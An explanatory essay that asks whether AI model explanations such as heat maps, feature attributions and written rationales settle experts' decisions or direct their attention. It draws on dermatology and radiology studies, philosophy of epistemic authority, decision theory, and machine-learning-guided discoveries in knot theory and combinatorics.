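# Whether model explanations settle decisions or direct expert attention

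## What is the difference between an explanation that settles a decision and one that directs attention?

A model explanation accompanies a model's prediction and is meant to show what the prediction rests on. Doctors, fraud analysts and other experts may see it on the screen next to the prediction. The usual argument for providing one is that a prediction alone gives an expert little to judge by. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) compare a prediction alone to a pathology report that consists of the word "malignant" and a confidence of 94%. An explanation settles the decision when the expert accepts it as the answer, or as sufficient proof of the answer, without making her own check. It directs her attention when it changes what she examines and she then bases her decision on what she finds.

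A dermatologist is examining a patient's mole, which a model has classified as melanoma from a photograph. The model's output includes a heat map that colours the parts of the image that influenced the prediction, in this case one edge of the mole. She could accept the map as proof that the classification is correct, because the highlighted area seems plausible, and book the excision. She could weigh the map as one piece of evidence alongside the patient's history and her own impression. Or she could examine that edge with a dermatoscope (a lit magnifier), and a biopsy if necessary, and judge by what she finds there.

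### What each use asks of the heat map

A heat map is not enough to settle the diagnosis. Durak and colleagues distinguish plausibility, which is agreement with what a clinician would expect to see, from faithfulness, which is the degree to which the explanation reflects the computation the model actually performed. The dermatologist can judge plausibility by eye, but cannot tell by looking whether a plausible map is also faithful. The review cites an experiment in which several widely used methods kept producing similar heat maps after researchers had progressively randomised the model's learned parameters, which suggests that edges and textures in the image were driving the maps. Even a perfectly faithful map would show only what moved the prediction, not whether the mole is malignant. The review advises that a correctly placed map should still prompt the clinician to confirm the finding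 independently.

A more modest use of the map is to weigh it as evidence about how far to trust the verdict. It is not independent evidence about the mole, because the same model produced both the map and the verdict. If the map highlights a ruler or a stray hair, that is a reason to trust the verdict less. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes people reasoning in this way. Its 26 participants, most of them technically trained, thought aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies with a model's help. Some overrode the model because they already had a strong view of the answer. Others did so because they thought the features in the explanation were poor grounds for the prediction, or that the model would handle that type of case badly.

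A heat map that looks implausible can still direct attention to useful evidence. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, computed heat maps for a neural network trained on seven kinds of pigmented lesion. The area outside the lesion influenced predictions of actinic keratoses, which are growths caused by sun damage, more than it influenced predictions of other categories. Anyone judging the maps by plausibility would have marked them down, with some reason, because models have detected collapsed lungs from the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. The researchers instead asked what was in the surrounding skin. Chronic sun damage is always present around an actinic keratosis but not necessarily around other lesions, and they suspected that clinicians who concentrate on the lesion miss it. After they taught medical students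 to look for it, correct diagnoses of these growths rose from 32.5% to 47.3% among 189 raters. The students could see the sun damage themselves, so they did not have to trust a heat map.

### Kinds of explanation

Heat maps are a type of feature attribution, a method that scores how much each input (a measurement, a word, a pixel) influenced a prediction. LIME, a common method, masks parts of an image in many combinations, records how the model's output changes and fits a simpler model to the results. SHAP, another common method, gives each input a share of the prediction, using a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing credit among players. The heat maps in the skin cancer study came from Grad-CAM. It works backwards from the predicted class to the network's last convolutional layer, a late stage of processing that still roughly preserves position in the image, and colours the regions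 that contributed most.

An example-based explanation shows the expert other cases. The simplest version searches a database for images that the network represents similarly to the current one and displays them with their known diagnoses. A counterfactual version shows an altered case, such as the same mole with a smoother outline, that would have received a different prediction.

Concept-based explanations use terms that experts already have, such as an irregular border. One technique collects images with and without the concept, finds the direction in the network's internal representation that separates the two sets, and measures how often a shift in that direction raises the score for a diagnosis. Developers can also build the concepts into the network from the start. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*,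 trained a classifier partly on features that dermatologists had annotated, so that it returns a diagnosis, a named feature and the region where that feature appears.

Finally, written rationales are reasons in ordinary language that a language model generates along with its answer. They read like a colleague's reasoning, but Durak and colleagues warn that they may be after-the-fact rationalisations with no reliable connection to how the model reached the prediction.

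Any method on this list can settle the dermatologist's decision or direct her attention, depending on how she uses its output.

| Explanation | It settles the decision when she... | It directs her attention when she... |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution: a high score for diameter | takes the score as the reason the mole is malignant | measures the mole again and checks old photographs for growth |
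| Heat map: colour over one edge | records the coloured edge as a sign of cancer | puts the dermatoscope to that edge |
| Example-based: similar past melanomas | concludes that this mole must be one too | compares the cases and looks for where this mole differs |
| Concept-based: "irregular border" | copies the phrase into her notes | traces the border herself |
| Written rationale: a paragraph of reasons | signs underneath it | turns each factual claim into something to check on the skin |

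Machine learning researchers have mostly studied explanation methods rather than how people use explanations. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% presented new methods and 11% included user studies. They argue that a definition of explanation has to start from its purpose, whether debugging, auditing, scientific insight or decision support, and that people often discard explanations without acting on them.

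The explanation method still affects how easily an expert can check a model's answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In the paper's maze example, a model answers that a route exists and highlights it. The person can then trace the route to see whether the answer is right, without having to solve the maze. Most explanations in common use, including feature weights, describe how the model arrived at its prediction but don't provide a comparable way to check it.

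This standard is stricter than directing attention, since a heat map can direct the dermatologist to useful evidence without containing any. Just as a faulty route does not show that the maze has no route, a normal-looking edge does not show that the mole is benign. If the coloured edge turns out to be normal, she still has to examine the rest of the mole.

### The expert as authority and the expert as adviser

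Before machine learning existed, philosophers were already debating whether to trust a human expert's answer or look into the matter oneself. On one view, which Zagzebski (2014) defends in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, an expert is an authority in a sense modelled on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority. When I recognise someone as an authority, her believing something gives me a reason to believe it that replaces my other reasons rather than adding to them. I still have the other reasons in mind, but they no longer count, much as a driver who stops at a red light does not weigh the law against her hurry. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Epistemic Authority*, the book in which Zagzebski first set this out, describes a further condition called content-independence, which means that if the authority had believed something else, I would have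 had the same reason to believe that instead. Zagzebski allows that inanimate things such as GPS systems can be authoritative, although she thinks that trust between persons makes for a stronger kind of authority. A sufficiently accurate diagnostic model would seem to qualify on the same terms as the GPS.

The best argument for this view concerns track records. Lackey (2018) quotes it from Raz in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* before arguing against it. Suppose that the model errs less often than the dermatologist, and that she gives its verdict extra weight without letting it replace her own judgement. When the extra weight leads her to accept the model's answer, she errs as often as the model does, but when she still disagrees, she errs at her own, higher rate. Disagreeing with the model therefore makes her less accurate.

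A doctor who overrides a more accurate model without knowing when it is wrong can make more errors than if she always followed it. In a hypothetical example, she misjudges 20 of every 100 moles and the model misjudges 10. Their errors are independent, and the only possible answers are melanoma and benign. They will disagree on about 26 moles, and the model will be right about 18 of these and she about 8. If she always follows the model, she makes 10 errors. If she overrides it in half of the disagreements, without being able to tell which ones it got wrong, she makes 15.

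However, Raz's argument holds only if no other relevant information is available. Lackey replies that there are better policies than constant deference, such as following the authority except when one knows that it is wrong. Suppose that a close look at the disputed moles lets the dermatologist catch six of the model's eight errors there, but also leads her to override it wrongly twice. Her total errors fall to 6, below the model's 10. She can follow such a policy only if her own reasons still count. Lackey adds that even a good track record would not require the authority's word to replace her reasons, since someone could reach the same answers by keeping all her reasons and giving the authority's word so much weight that it always won. But giving the model's word that much weight has the same practical result as letting the model settle the matter.

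Whether people can pick their exceptions well can partly be tested. In an experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, raters diagnosed lesions before and after seeing the network's probabilities for each diagnosis. The most experienced raters' accuracy rose by 13.4% where they had been unsure, but did not measurably improve where they had been confident, because they were usually right already. The least experienced tended to accept a contradicting prediction even when they had been confident. Lackey's policy therefore looks workable for an experienced dermatologist but much riskier for a novice.

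Lackey's view is that experts are always advisers, whose word is evidence to be combined with whatever other evidence one has. Her model is the expert witness. A court does not tell jurors to replace their reasons with the witness's conclusion, and if it did there would be little point in having a jury. The strongest argument for her view is that a listener needs background knowledge to notice that something has gone wrong. If my pastor tells me that women are morally inferior to men, I find the claim outrageous because of everything else I know about men and women, but on the authority view his word has replaced that knowledge.

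Zagzebski answers that an authority can lose its standing by giving an absurd instruction. A patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour trusts the doctor less than she trusts her own belief that the dose is too high. Lackey regards this as still weighing the doctor's judgement against the patient's own. *Preemptive Authority*, a later defence of the authority view, argues instead that outrageousness alone is no ground for rejecting an expert judgement, since some outrageous judgements are true, and that the authority view can still explain why others are rejected. This is relevant to the dermatologist, because she could learn nothing from a model that never surprised her.

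Two further objections apply closely to her situation. Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, raises the case where the person and the authority already agree. If the dermatologist suspected melanoma from the look of the border, and then replaces that reason with the fact that the model returned "melanoma", she has less support for the same belief. The philosopher Arnon Keren, whom Zagzebski discusses, points out that a believer can suspend judgement instead of believing or disbelieving, which may be wiser when she and the expert disagree. In a clinic, that would often mean a biopsy. Zagzebski replies that the authority can also return "inconclusive", and that one does best to follow it then too.

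Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, extends the dispute to AI systems. He uses "AI Preemptionism" for the view that a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons, and he thinks the familiar objections are stronger for AI than for people. An opaque system gives no sign of hesitation, and a doctor who defers entirely to it gives up her own reasoning and receives none in return. Lange proposes treating the output as one reason among others. The user would defer by default, but not when the case lies outside the domain in which the system was validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable human or system gives a different answer, or she has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

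The default makes this less of an adviser view than it first appears, because a user who notices none of these things, perhaps because she never looks, will behave just as a preemptionist would. Lange thinks few current systems easily meet the conditions for deference, although narrow, clinically validated imaging tools can come close. *Experts or Authorities? (2024)* goes further. It denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate they are, and so rejects any obligation to rely on them.

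Explanations add a complication that the debate over testimony did not face. On Lackey's account, an adviser gives reasons and answers questions. A heat map next to a verdict looks like an adviser's reasons, but it cannot answer questions, and the dermatologist may accept the verdict and map together just as she would have accepted the verdict alone. An explanation on the screen therefore doesn't indicate that the expert is treating the model as an adviser, and one has to observe the expert to find out.

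### Signs of which use is in play

The most direct sign that an explanation directed attention rather than settled the decision is that the clinician gathered new evidence after seeing it. In a clinic, this could be a dermatoscope image of the mole's edge, a comparison with the patient's other moles, or a biopsy request. Reader studies, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of images, provide fewer such signs, but eye tracking can recover some of them. Chanda and colleagues tracked the gaze of 76 dermatologists who each diagnosed 16 images, first with a plain prediction and then with explanations added. With the plain prediction, their eyes came to rest 14.2 times on average when they agreed with the classifier and 19.6 times when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7.

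Disagreement evidently coincided with a longer search. Harder lesions might account for some of this, though difficulty correlated only weakly with the number of fixations when dermatologists saw only the prediction (0.14), and not at all when they also saw explanations. The rise in both figures with explanations is harder to interpret, because explanations also add material to read, and a fixation count doesn't show whether a dermatologist was studying the edge of the mole or the caption.

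One can also ask whether the decision would stand if someone deleted the explanation from the record. It would stand if the dermatologist's notes describe something on the skin that another dermatologist could confirm, even if she would never have looked at that edge had the map not coloured it. Philosophers of science draw the same distinction between how a person comes upon an idea and what justifies it. If the notes contain only the verdict and the position of the colour, deleting the explanation leaves nothing to support the decision.

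The last sign is whether the dermatologist can say what would have changed her mind. If she let the map settle the matter, her acceptance was content-independent, and she would have accepted a map with the colour in the centre, or a verdict of "benign" instead of "melanoma", just as readily. A dermatologist who examined the edge can name the finding that would have led her to reject the verdict. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague told her so in passing. The diagnosis is correct, and Matilda may know that it is, but she has not seen the scans and cannot answer questions about them. A dermatologist who has only the heat map is in the same position when her patient asks why the mole has to come off.

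An expert can easily compose such answers afterwards, and once she has accepted a verdict, she may see whatever she expects at the coloured edge. It is therefore more informative to ask her early and have her write down what would count against melanoma before she picks up the dermatoscope.

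## What can an explanation add to what the expert already has?

A radiologist reading a scan already has the whole image, and a heat map of it adds no new observation of the patient. The heat map can still change where she looks, and therefore what she decides. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to measure that change using statistical decision theory, which values information by how much it improves the recipient's choices.

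### The value of an explanation

The framework starts from a decision under uncertainty, in which the expert must choose an action (biopsy or no biopsy) without knowing the state of the world (whether the patient has cancer). Each combination of state and action has a payoff. The model takes in the case, x, and returns a prediction, ŷ. A fixed procedure then computes the explanation, z = E(ŷ, x), from the prediction and the case. The expert may also know things the model never received, such as what she felt when she examined the patient. The value of the explanation is her expected payoff with all of this information, minus her expected payoff with everything except z.

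For an ideal reasoner, this value is zero. Guo and colleagues derive this from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a source of information cannot make it more informative. Anyone who has x and ŷ could in principle work out z, so z contains no more information about the patient, just as underlining words on a page adds nothing to the text. The prediction ŷ is redundant for the same reason if the ideal reasoner can see everything the model received.

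This assumes that she sees all of the model's inputs, knows exactly how often each combination of image, prediction and explanation occurs with cancer, and can work out the best action without time or effort. A radiologist never meets the last two conditions and may not meet the first. If the model also used earlier scans that she cannot open, a heat map over those scans could give even an ideal reasoner new information.

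Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* says explanations help real people by "unlocking" information that was already in the case. An expert may have missed some of that information, such as a faint shadow, and the explanation makes it easier to find. Or she may have seen everything but lack the time to act on it consistently. Comparing the explanation with her own idea of what the disease looks like can then help her estimate whether the prediction is right. Both benefits depend on what she already knows. Someone with no idea how images relate to disease, or how good the model is, has no grounds for judging the explanation and would gain only if it stated how likely the prediction was to be correct.

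An experiment can measure an explanation's value directly by giving the explanation to some people and withholding it from others. Guo and colleagues recommend first calculating two upper limits. One is how much an ideal reasoner would gain from seeing the individual cases rather than knowing only the base rate. The other is how much the same reasoner would gain from the cases after learning what people had decided unaided. If the second limit is small, people already use most of the information in the cases, and an explanation can add little.

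They apply this to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, which they did badly on their own. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Random highlights carry no information about a review, so much of the benefit probably came from something other than the content of the explanation. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations could add almost nothing to what people had already learned from the text, and accuracy changed by −2 to +1 percentage points.

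Explanations may just make people more likely to follow the model's advice, which improves decisions when the model is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations raised appropriate reliance (following correct advice and overriding incorrect advice) by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode incorrect advice less often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the experiment found no evidence that explanations helped them tell correct advice from incorrect.

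### A biopsy decision with invented numbers

Suppose a model flags the scans of 100 patients, 30 of whom have cancer. The radiologist considers finding one cancer worth three needless biopsies, so she scores 3 for each cancer she biopsies, −1 for each benign lesion she biopsies and 0 for each patient she leaves alone. A biopsy is then worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer is above one in four. She knows only that each flagged patient has a 30% chance of cancer, so her best choice is to biopsy all 100, which scores 30 × 3 − 70 = 20.

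The model then gives her a heat map for each scan, and she checks the coloured region for a sign that appears in 80% of cancers and 10% of benign cases. She finds it in 24 of the cancers and 7 of the benign cases. If she biopsies only those 31 patients, she scores 24 × 3 − 7 = 65.

| What the radiologist does | Cancers found | Needless biopsies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies every flagged patient without a map | 30 | 70 | 20 |
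| Accepts the map as confirmation and biopsies every flagged patient | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| Checks the coloured region and biopsies only if she finds the sign | 24 | 7 | 65 |
| Does the same, but half of the maps are misplaced | 12 | 3.5 | 32.5 |

If she accepts the map as confirmation, the score stays at 20, because she does what she would have done without it. All of the gain of 45 comes from the check.

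The gain is due to the map only if she would not have made the check anyway. If she routinely searches the whole image for the sign, she already scores 65 and the map adds nothing. But suppose the effort of searching a whole image lowers her score by as much as half a needless biopsy. Searching 100 images would subtract 50 and leave her with 15, which is less than she gets by biopsying everyone, so she doesn't search. If the map reduces the effort to the equivalent of a twentieth of a needless biopsy per image, she loses 5 and keeps 60. The map helps a busy expert by making it easier to look for a sign that an ideal reasoner would have found without it.

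If a misplaced map leads her to look in the wrong region, find nothing and biopsy no one, she scores 0. When a share m of the maps is misplaced at random, her score is 65 × (1 − m). Once m exceeds about 69%, her score falls below the 20 she would get by ignoring the maps and biopsying everyone. With half of the maps misplaced, she still scores higher than she would by biopsying everyone, but she misses 18 of the 30 cancers.

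That in turn reflects the low weight given to finding a cancer. If finding one cancer justifies more than 10.5 needless biopsies, relying on the sign does more harm than good, because it misses six cancers to avoid 63 needless biopsies. She should then biopsy everyone, whether or not she sees the sign, and a map that leads her to it has no value for the decision, even if it is never misplaced.

Guo and colleagues study a similar decision using real chest X-rays, with blood tests to establish which patients had heart dysfunction. They estimate that an ideal reasoner who saw the cases would get a payoff about a quarter higher than one who knew only the base rate. The explanations alone carried much less of this information, although similar past cases carried more than LIME or SHAP scores. Most of the possible gain was in the images, so a doctor could get it only by looking at them again.

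### Why an explanation seldom settles a case

A radiologist could skip her own check only if the map were faithful, and some people who use explanation methods do not test for that. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of the methods. They found that 23.5% had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44.1% reported not knowing how to check an explanation's quality as a difficulty.

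Faithfulness is also hardest to guarantee where people most want explanations. Hullman (2023) reports a similar argument from a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg. SHAP accurately describes a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input. When inputs interact, a complete description also needs terms for the combinations that matter, and 20 inputs have more than a million possible combinations. A single score per input averages over all these combinations.

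Interactions between features are one reason explanation methods disagree. Suppose a model adds 1 point to a lesion's score if the lesion is both dense and irregular, and 0.6 if it is large, and a particular lesion is all three. One method removes each feature on its own. Removing density or irregularity lowers the score by 1, and removing size lowers it by 0.6, so size ranks last. Another method starts with none of the features and adds each one on its own. Density and irregularity then add nothing and size adds 0.6, so size ranks first. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added, which gives 0.5 each to density and irregularity and 0.6 to size. All three results correctly describe the model.

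*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable, but argues that the most commonly reported disagreements arise because the methods compute different quantities. *GRANITE* (2026) proposes dividing cases into regions where interactions matter less, so that the methods agree more closely. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that even a single method can give different results if its user changes the baseline, the reference input that the method compares with the actual one. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), two models that make the same predictions can have different feature attributions.

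These reasons are little help to someone who has to choose between two explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which one method showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against. In a separate online study with 24 data scientists, 86% of responses revealed either an arbitrary rule, such as going with a favourite method, or no idea how to resolve the conflict. Two maps that colour different regions are therefore a serious problem for a radiologist who wants a map to settle the case, but a radiologist who only wants to know where to look can check both regions.

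Even an exact explanation of how a model reached its diagnosis would not show whether the diagnosis is right. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. A model classifies the review as positive and highlights the favourable phrases, which are a credible reason for a wrong answer. Conversely, a model may highlight an artefact outside the lung and still be right that the patient has cancer, so a doctor who rejects the answer because of the highlight makes a mistake.

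For the same reason, a map that highlights the wrong region in the biopsy example may still be faithful to the model. If the model had learned to recognise chest drains, a faithful map would always direct the radiologist to the drain. An unfaithful map would help her more if it happened to highlight the right region.

### Conclusions that an explanation cannot support

People also read answers into explanations that do not contain them. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, tested this with 316 online participants, most of whom knew little about AI, and a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Some participants saw feature attributions for individual applicants, and others saw curves showing how an applicant's score would change if one input varied while the rest stayed fixed. Each participant answered ten questions, six of which could not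 be answered from the explanation, and could always choose "cannot tell from this explanation".

Participants who had only the feature attributions got 67.6% of the answerable questions right but recognised just 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. Those who had only the curves recognised 16.4%. Earlier interviews with nine people showed how such mistakes happen. One interviewee saw that three features had counted against an applicant and concluded that the applicant needed to increase them. That doesn't follow, because a feature attribution describes the effect of the feature's current value, not what a different value would do. All nine treated the size or shape of a curve as a measure of how much the feature had affected the applicant's score.

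Giving the interviewees more explanations did not reliably correct them. When they saw three kinds side by side, some took apparent agreement between two as proof that they had read the first one correctly. In the online study, a chatbot that pointed out what the explanation could not show raised recognition of unanswerable questions to 49.7% for attributions and 34.3% for curves. When the chatbot also supplied an explanation that answered the question, recognition rose to 65.7% and 60.6%. Participants also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not merely learned to choose "cannot tell" more often.

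Technical training may not prevent such errors. Xuan and colleagues cite earlier research in which data scientists misused interpretability tools. A radiologist would make a similar mistake if she assumed an uncoloured region of a heat map was healthy, when the lack of colour means only that the region had little influence on the model's score.

### When a person can verify the answer

Some explanations let a person check a model's answer directly. Fok and Weld give the examples of a highlighted route through a maze and a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that a model highlights when it answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm. They compare such cases to NP-complete problems, for which finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick. On their account, such an explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. The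 encyclopaedia sentence would confirm "Ulm" even if the model had produced that answer in an entirely different way.

Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, predictions and confidence scores without explanations had achieved as much. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results had been published.

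One of the five experiments directly tested the effect of the effort needed to check the AI's advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked 340 people which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half of them also saw the AI's route highlighted, and whenever the advice was wrong, the route ran through a wall. The highlighted routes reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. In a small maze, finding the way out takes about as much effort as checking a highlighted route, so the explanation doesn't make the task easier.

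Another 170 participants received the same routes as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze. They over-relied on the answers no less than people who saw only the answer. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong answer. But mazes are an unusually favourable case, because every wrong answer came with a visible error, while a heat map for a wrong diagnosis may not contain one.

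Written rationales also often take a lot of work to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge whether a language model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. The students were right in 83.6% of their judgements when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. Each condition had 152 judgements, so the gap is four correct judgements. That is too few to show that the reasoning did harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

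Language models that had to judge the same answers without reasoning first did benefit from the written reasoning, improving from 55.0% to 84.8%. When they could work through the problem first, they reached 85.0% without it. The written reasoning replaced work these models could have done themselves, and an explanation helps a reasoner with limited time in the same way.

When Zhu and colleagues compared seven models, again with language models as raters, the most accurate ones tended to score among the lowest on how easy their reasoning was to check, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. Adding information from outside the reasoning helped, either by comparing it with alternative solutions or by checking facts against an external source, but rewording it did not. The proof that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation does not cover an external fact-check, which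 draws on more than the case and the prediction.

Source citations appear to work in a similar way. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, whereas citations were associated with less over-reliance. The review distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to check from those that make it look more authoritative.

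Guo and colleagues nevertheless reject the claim that an explanation must allow verification to help. They argue that it can also help people make better use of what they already know, as the heat map does in the biopsy example. Fok and Weld can accept much of this, because they treat verification as a matter of degree and allow that an explanation may help by making a check easier.

Some decisions have no easy check. When a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, she cannot yet verify it, because the outcome lies in the future and depends partly on chance. If she learns that the defendant's age raised the score, she still does not know whether the prediction is right. A radiologist can at least order a biopsy, though it is invasive. Mathematicians have a better check than either, because a proof can establish a conjecture regardless of how they came to suspect it.

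## How have explanations led mathematicians and scientists to findings they then proved or tested?

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind and mathematicians at Oxford and Sydney used feature attribution to find a new theorem about knots. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes their method, which is for mathematicians who suspect a relationship between two properties of an object but don't know what it is. They train a model to predict one property from the other. If it does better than chance, there is probably a relationship to find, and an attribution method indicates which inputs matter most to the predictions. The mathematicians then formulate a conjecture about those inputs and try to prove it.

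### A theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians tell knots apart by their invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however one bends or stretches the loop. Some invariants are geometric and describe the space around the knot. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number calculated from a surface whose edge is the knot. The two kinds come from quite different branches of mathematics, and the team wanted to find a link between them.

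*Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (Davis, 2021), a computer scientist's review of the work, reports that the team compiled the signature and about a dozen geometric invariants for 2.7 million knots. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants, and it was right 78% of the time. To find out which invariants mattered, they calculated how much the network's output changed when each input changed slightly. Three inputs stood out, all describing the surface of a thin tube around the knot. A curve called the meridian circles the tube, and another, the longitude, runs along it. Two of the inputs were the real and imaginary parts of μ, a complex number that gives the length and direction of the meridian. The third was λ, which gives the length of the longitude. A new network with only these three inputs did almost as well as the original.

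The attribution did not show how to combine the three numbers. The mathematicians worked that out themselves and defined a new quantity, the natural slope of a knot K:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ)

Re stands for the real part of a complex number. To picture the slope, imagine leaving the meridian at a right angle and going straight ahead across the surface of the tube until you meet the meridian again. You have then travelled one longitude minus some multiple of the meridian, and that multiple is the slope. When the mathematicians plotted the signature against the slope, the signature came out at roughly half the slope. They conjectured that

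|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁·vol(K) + c₂

Here σ(K) is the signature, vol(K) is the hyperbolic volume of the space around the knot, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that are the same for every knot. The gap between twice the signature and the slope never exceeds a limit that grows linearly with the volume.

Several large datasets supported this conjecture, but it was false. The mathematicians suspected that knots made from a particular kind of braid might violate it, generated about 36,000 of them and found counterexamples. They then proved a corrected version:

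|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c·vol(K)·inj(K)⁻³

The new term, inj(K), is the injectivity radius. This is roughly the radius of the largest ball that fits everywhere in the space around the knot, except near the knot, without overlapping itself. Because of the exponent, halving this radius makes the limit eight times larger. Davies and colleagues calculate from their data that the constant c must be at least 0.23392, and suggest that 0.3 may be enough. With c at 0.3, a hypothetical knot with volume 10 and injectivity radius 1 would have a gap of at most 3. If the radius were 0.5, the limit would be 24. In practice the radius is rarely very small, even for knots of large volume, so the theorem usually gives a useful limit.

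The attribution helped again with this correction, because the injectivity radius was among the next most influential inputs. But the mathematicians discovered that the first conjecture was false when they constructed knots to test it. Neither the attribution nor the network's accuracy had indicated this.

### A conjecture about permutations

The team also worked on the combinatorial invariance conjecture, which the mathematicians Lusztig and Dyer proposed independently in the 1980s. They studied the version about permutations, which are orderings of a list. Certain pairs of permutations have a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which mathematicians use to study symmetry. For example, the polynomial for 1234 and 3412 is 1 + q. Each such pair also has a graph called the Bruhat interval. Its points are the permutations that lie between the two, and its lines join permutations that differ by one swap.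 The conjecture is that the graph's shape, without any labels, determines the polynomial.

Some of the graphs had 362,880 points, too many to study by eye. The team trained a network on 24,000 examples, and it predicted the polynomial's four coefficients with accuracies between 63% and 98%. When they gave it only a part of each graph that earlier mathematical work had suggested, the accuracies rose to between 95.6% and 99%. They then used attribution to find the lines that mattered most to the predictions and looked up which swaps those lines represented. Compared with the graphs as a whole, these lines more often represented swaps involving the first or last position and less often swaps of neighbouring positions. The same pattern appeared when they retrained the network, although its input never included which swap each line represented.

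The mathematicians had not expected this. Thinking about why it happened led them to a way of splitting each graph into a hypercube (a cube in any number of dimensions) and a smaller graph of the kind that belongs to a list with one fewer item. They proved a formula that gives the polynomial from these two parts. However, finding this split requires the labels, which the conjecture does not allow. The team conjectured that the formula also works for any other split of the same kind that a graph may have. Proving this would prove combinatorial invariance for permutations. A computer check of about three million graphs for lists of up to seven items, and more than 130,000 for lists of eight or nine, found no exception.

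Mathematicians have since proved the hypercube conjecture for graphs that start from the unshuffled list. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (May 2026) still described the hypercube approach as very promising. By then, mathematicians had used a different approach to establish combinatorial invariance for every permutation graph up to length 10. A graph's length is the number of out-of-order pairs in its last permutation minus the number in its first.

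An internal OpenAI model then proved the whole conjecture, in a preprint that *Polytopal invariance for Lusztig's q-weight multiplicities* (2026) dates to 24 September 2026. The proof does not automatically establish the hypercube conjecture, which is stronger. *PatternMiner* (2026) is closer to the 2021 project in approach. It uses a language model to guide the training and interpretation of small models in a search for mathematical patterns. For this conjecture, that work produced a proof that any counterexample of length 13 would have to involve a list of 12 items and meet two further conditions. OpenAI's proof supersedes this result by ruling out counterexamples of any length.

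Mathematicians in this area still use AI systems for leads. In *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026) study a stronger version of the conjecture that remains open. They report that the AI models GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 suggested a formula without proving it and sketched a proof of a weaker result. The mathematicians left the weaker result out of the paper, but the sketch helped them prove the formula. The models also supplied the statement and proof of another theorem in the paper.

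### Did the knot theorem need a neural network?

Davis argues that the 2021 paper exaggerates the part that deep learning played. He divides the knot project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two of them, where the team established that the geometric invariants predict the signature and that three of them do most of the work. The slope alone predicts the signature with the same 78% accuracy as the full set. Writing μ as a + bi, Davis reduces the relationship that the network detected to

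σ ≈ λa / 2(a² + b²)

This is a simple function of three numbers. Neural networks are most useful for data such as images, which have many inputs and no small group of inputs that determines the answer. This problem had about a dozen inputs and millions of examples, so Davis thinks conventional statistics or a support vector machine (an older machine learning method) would have suited it better than a network with 200,000 parameters.

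He is probably right about the knots, although the relationship involves dividing by a² + b², so a plain linear regression might have missed it. He does not extend the criticism to the permutations, where the graphs are enormous and the relationship is complex. There he points to how much mathematical knowledge the team needed to design the network, choose its inputs and interpret the results.

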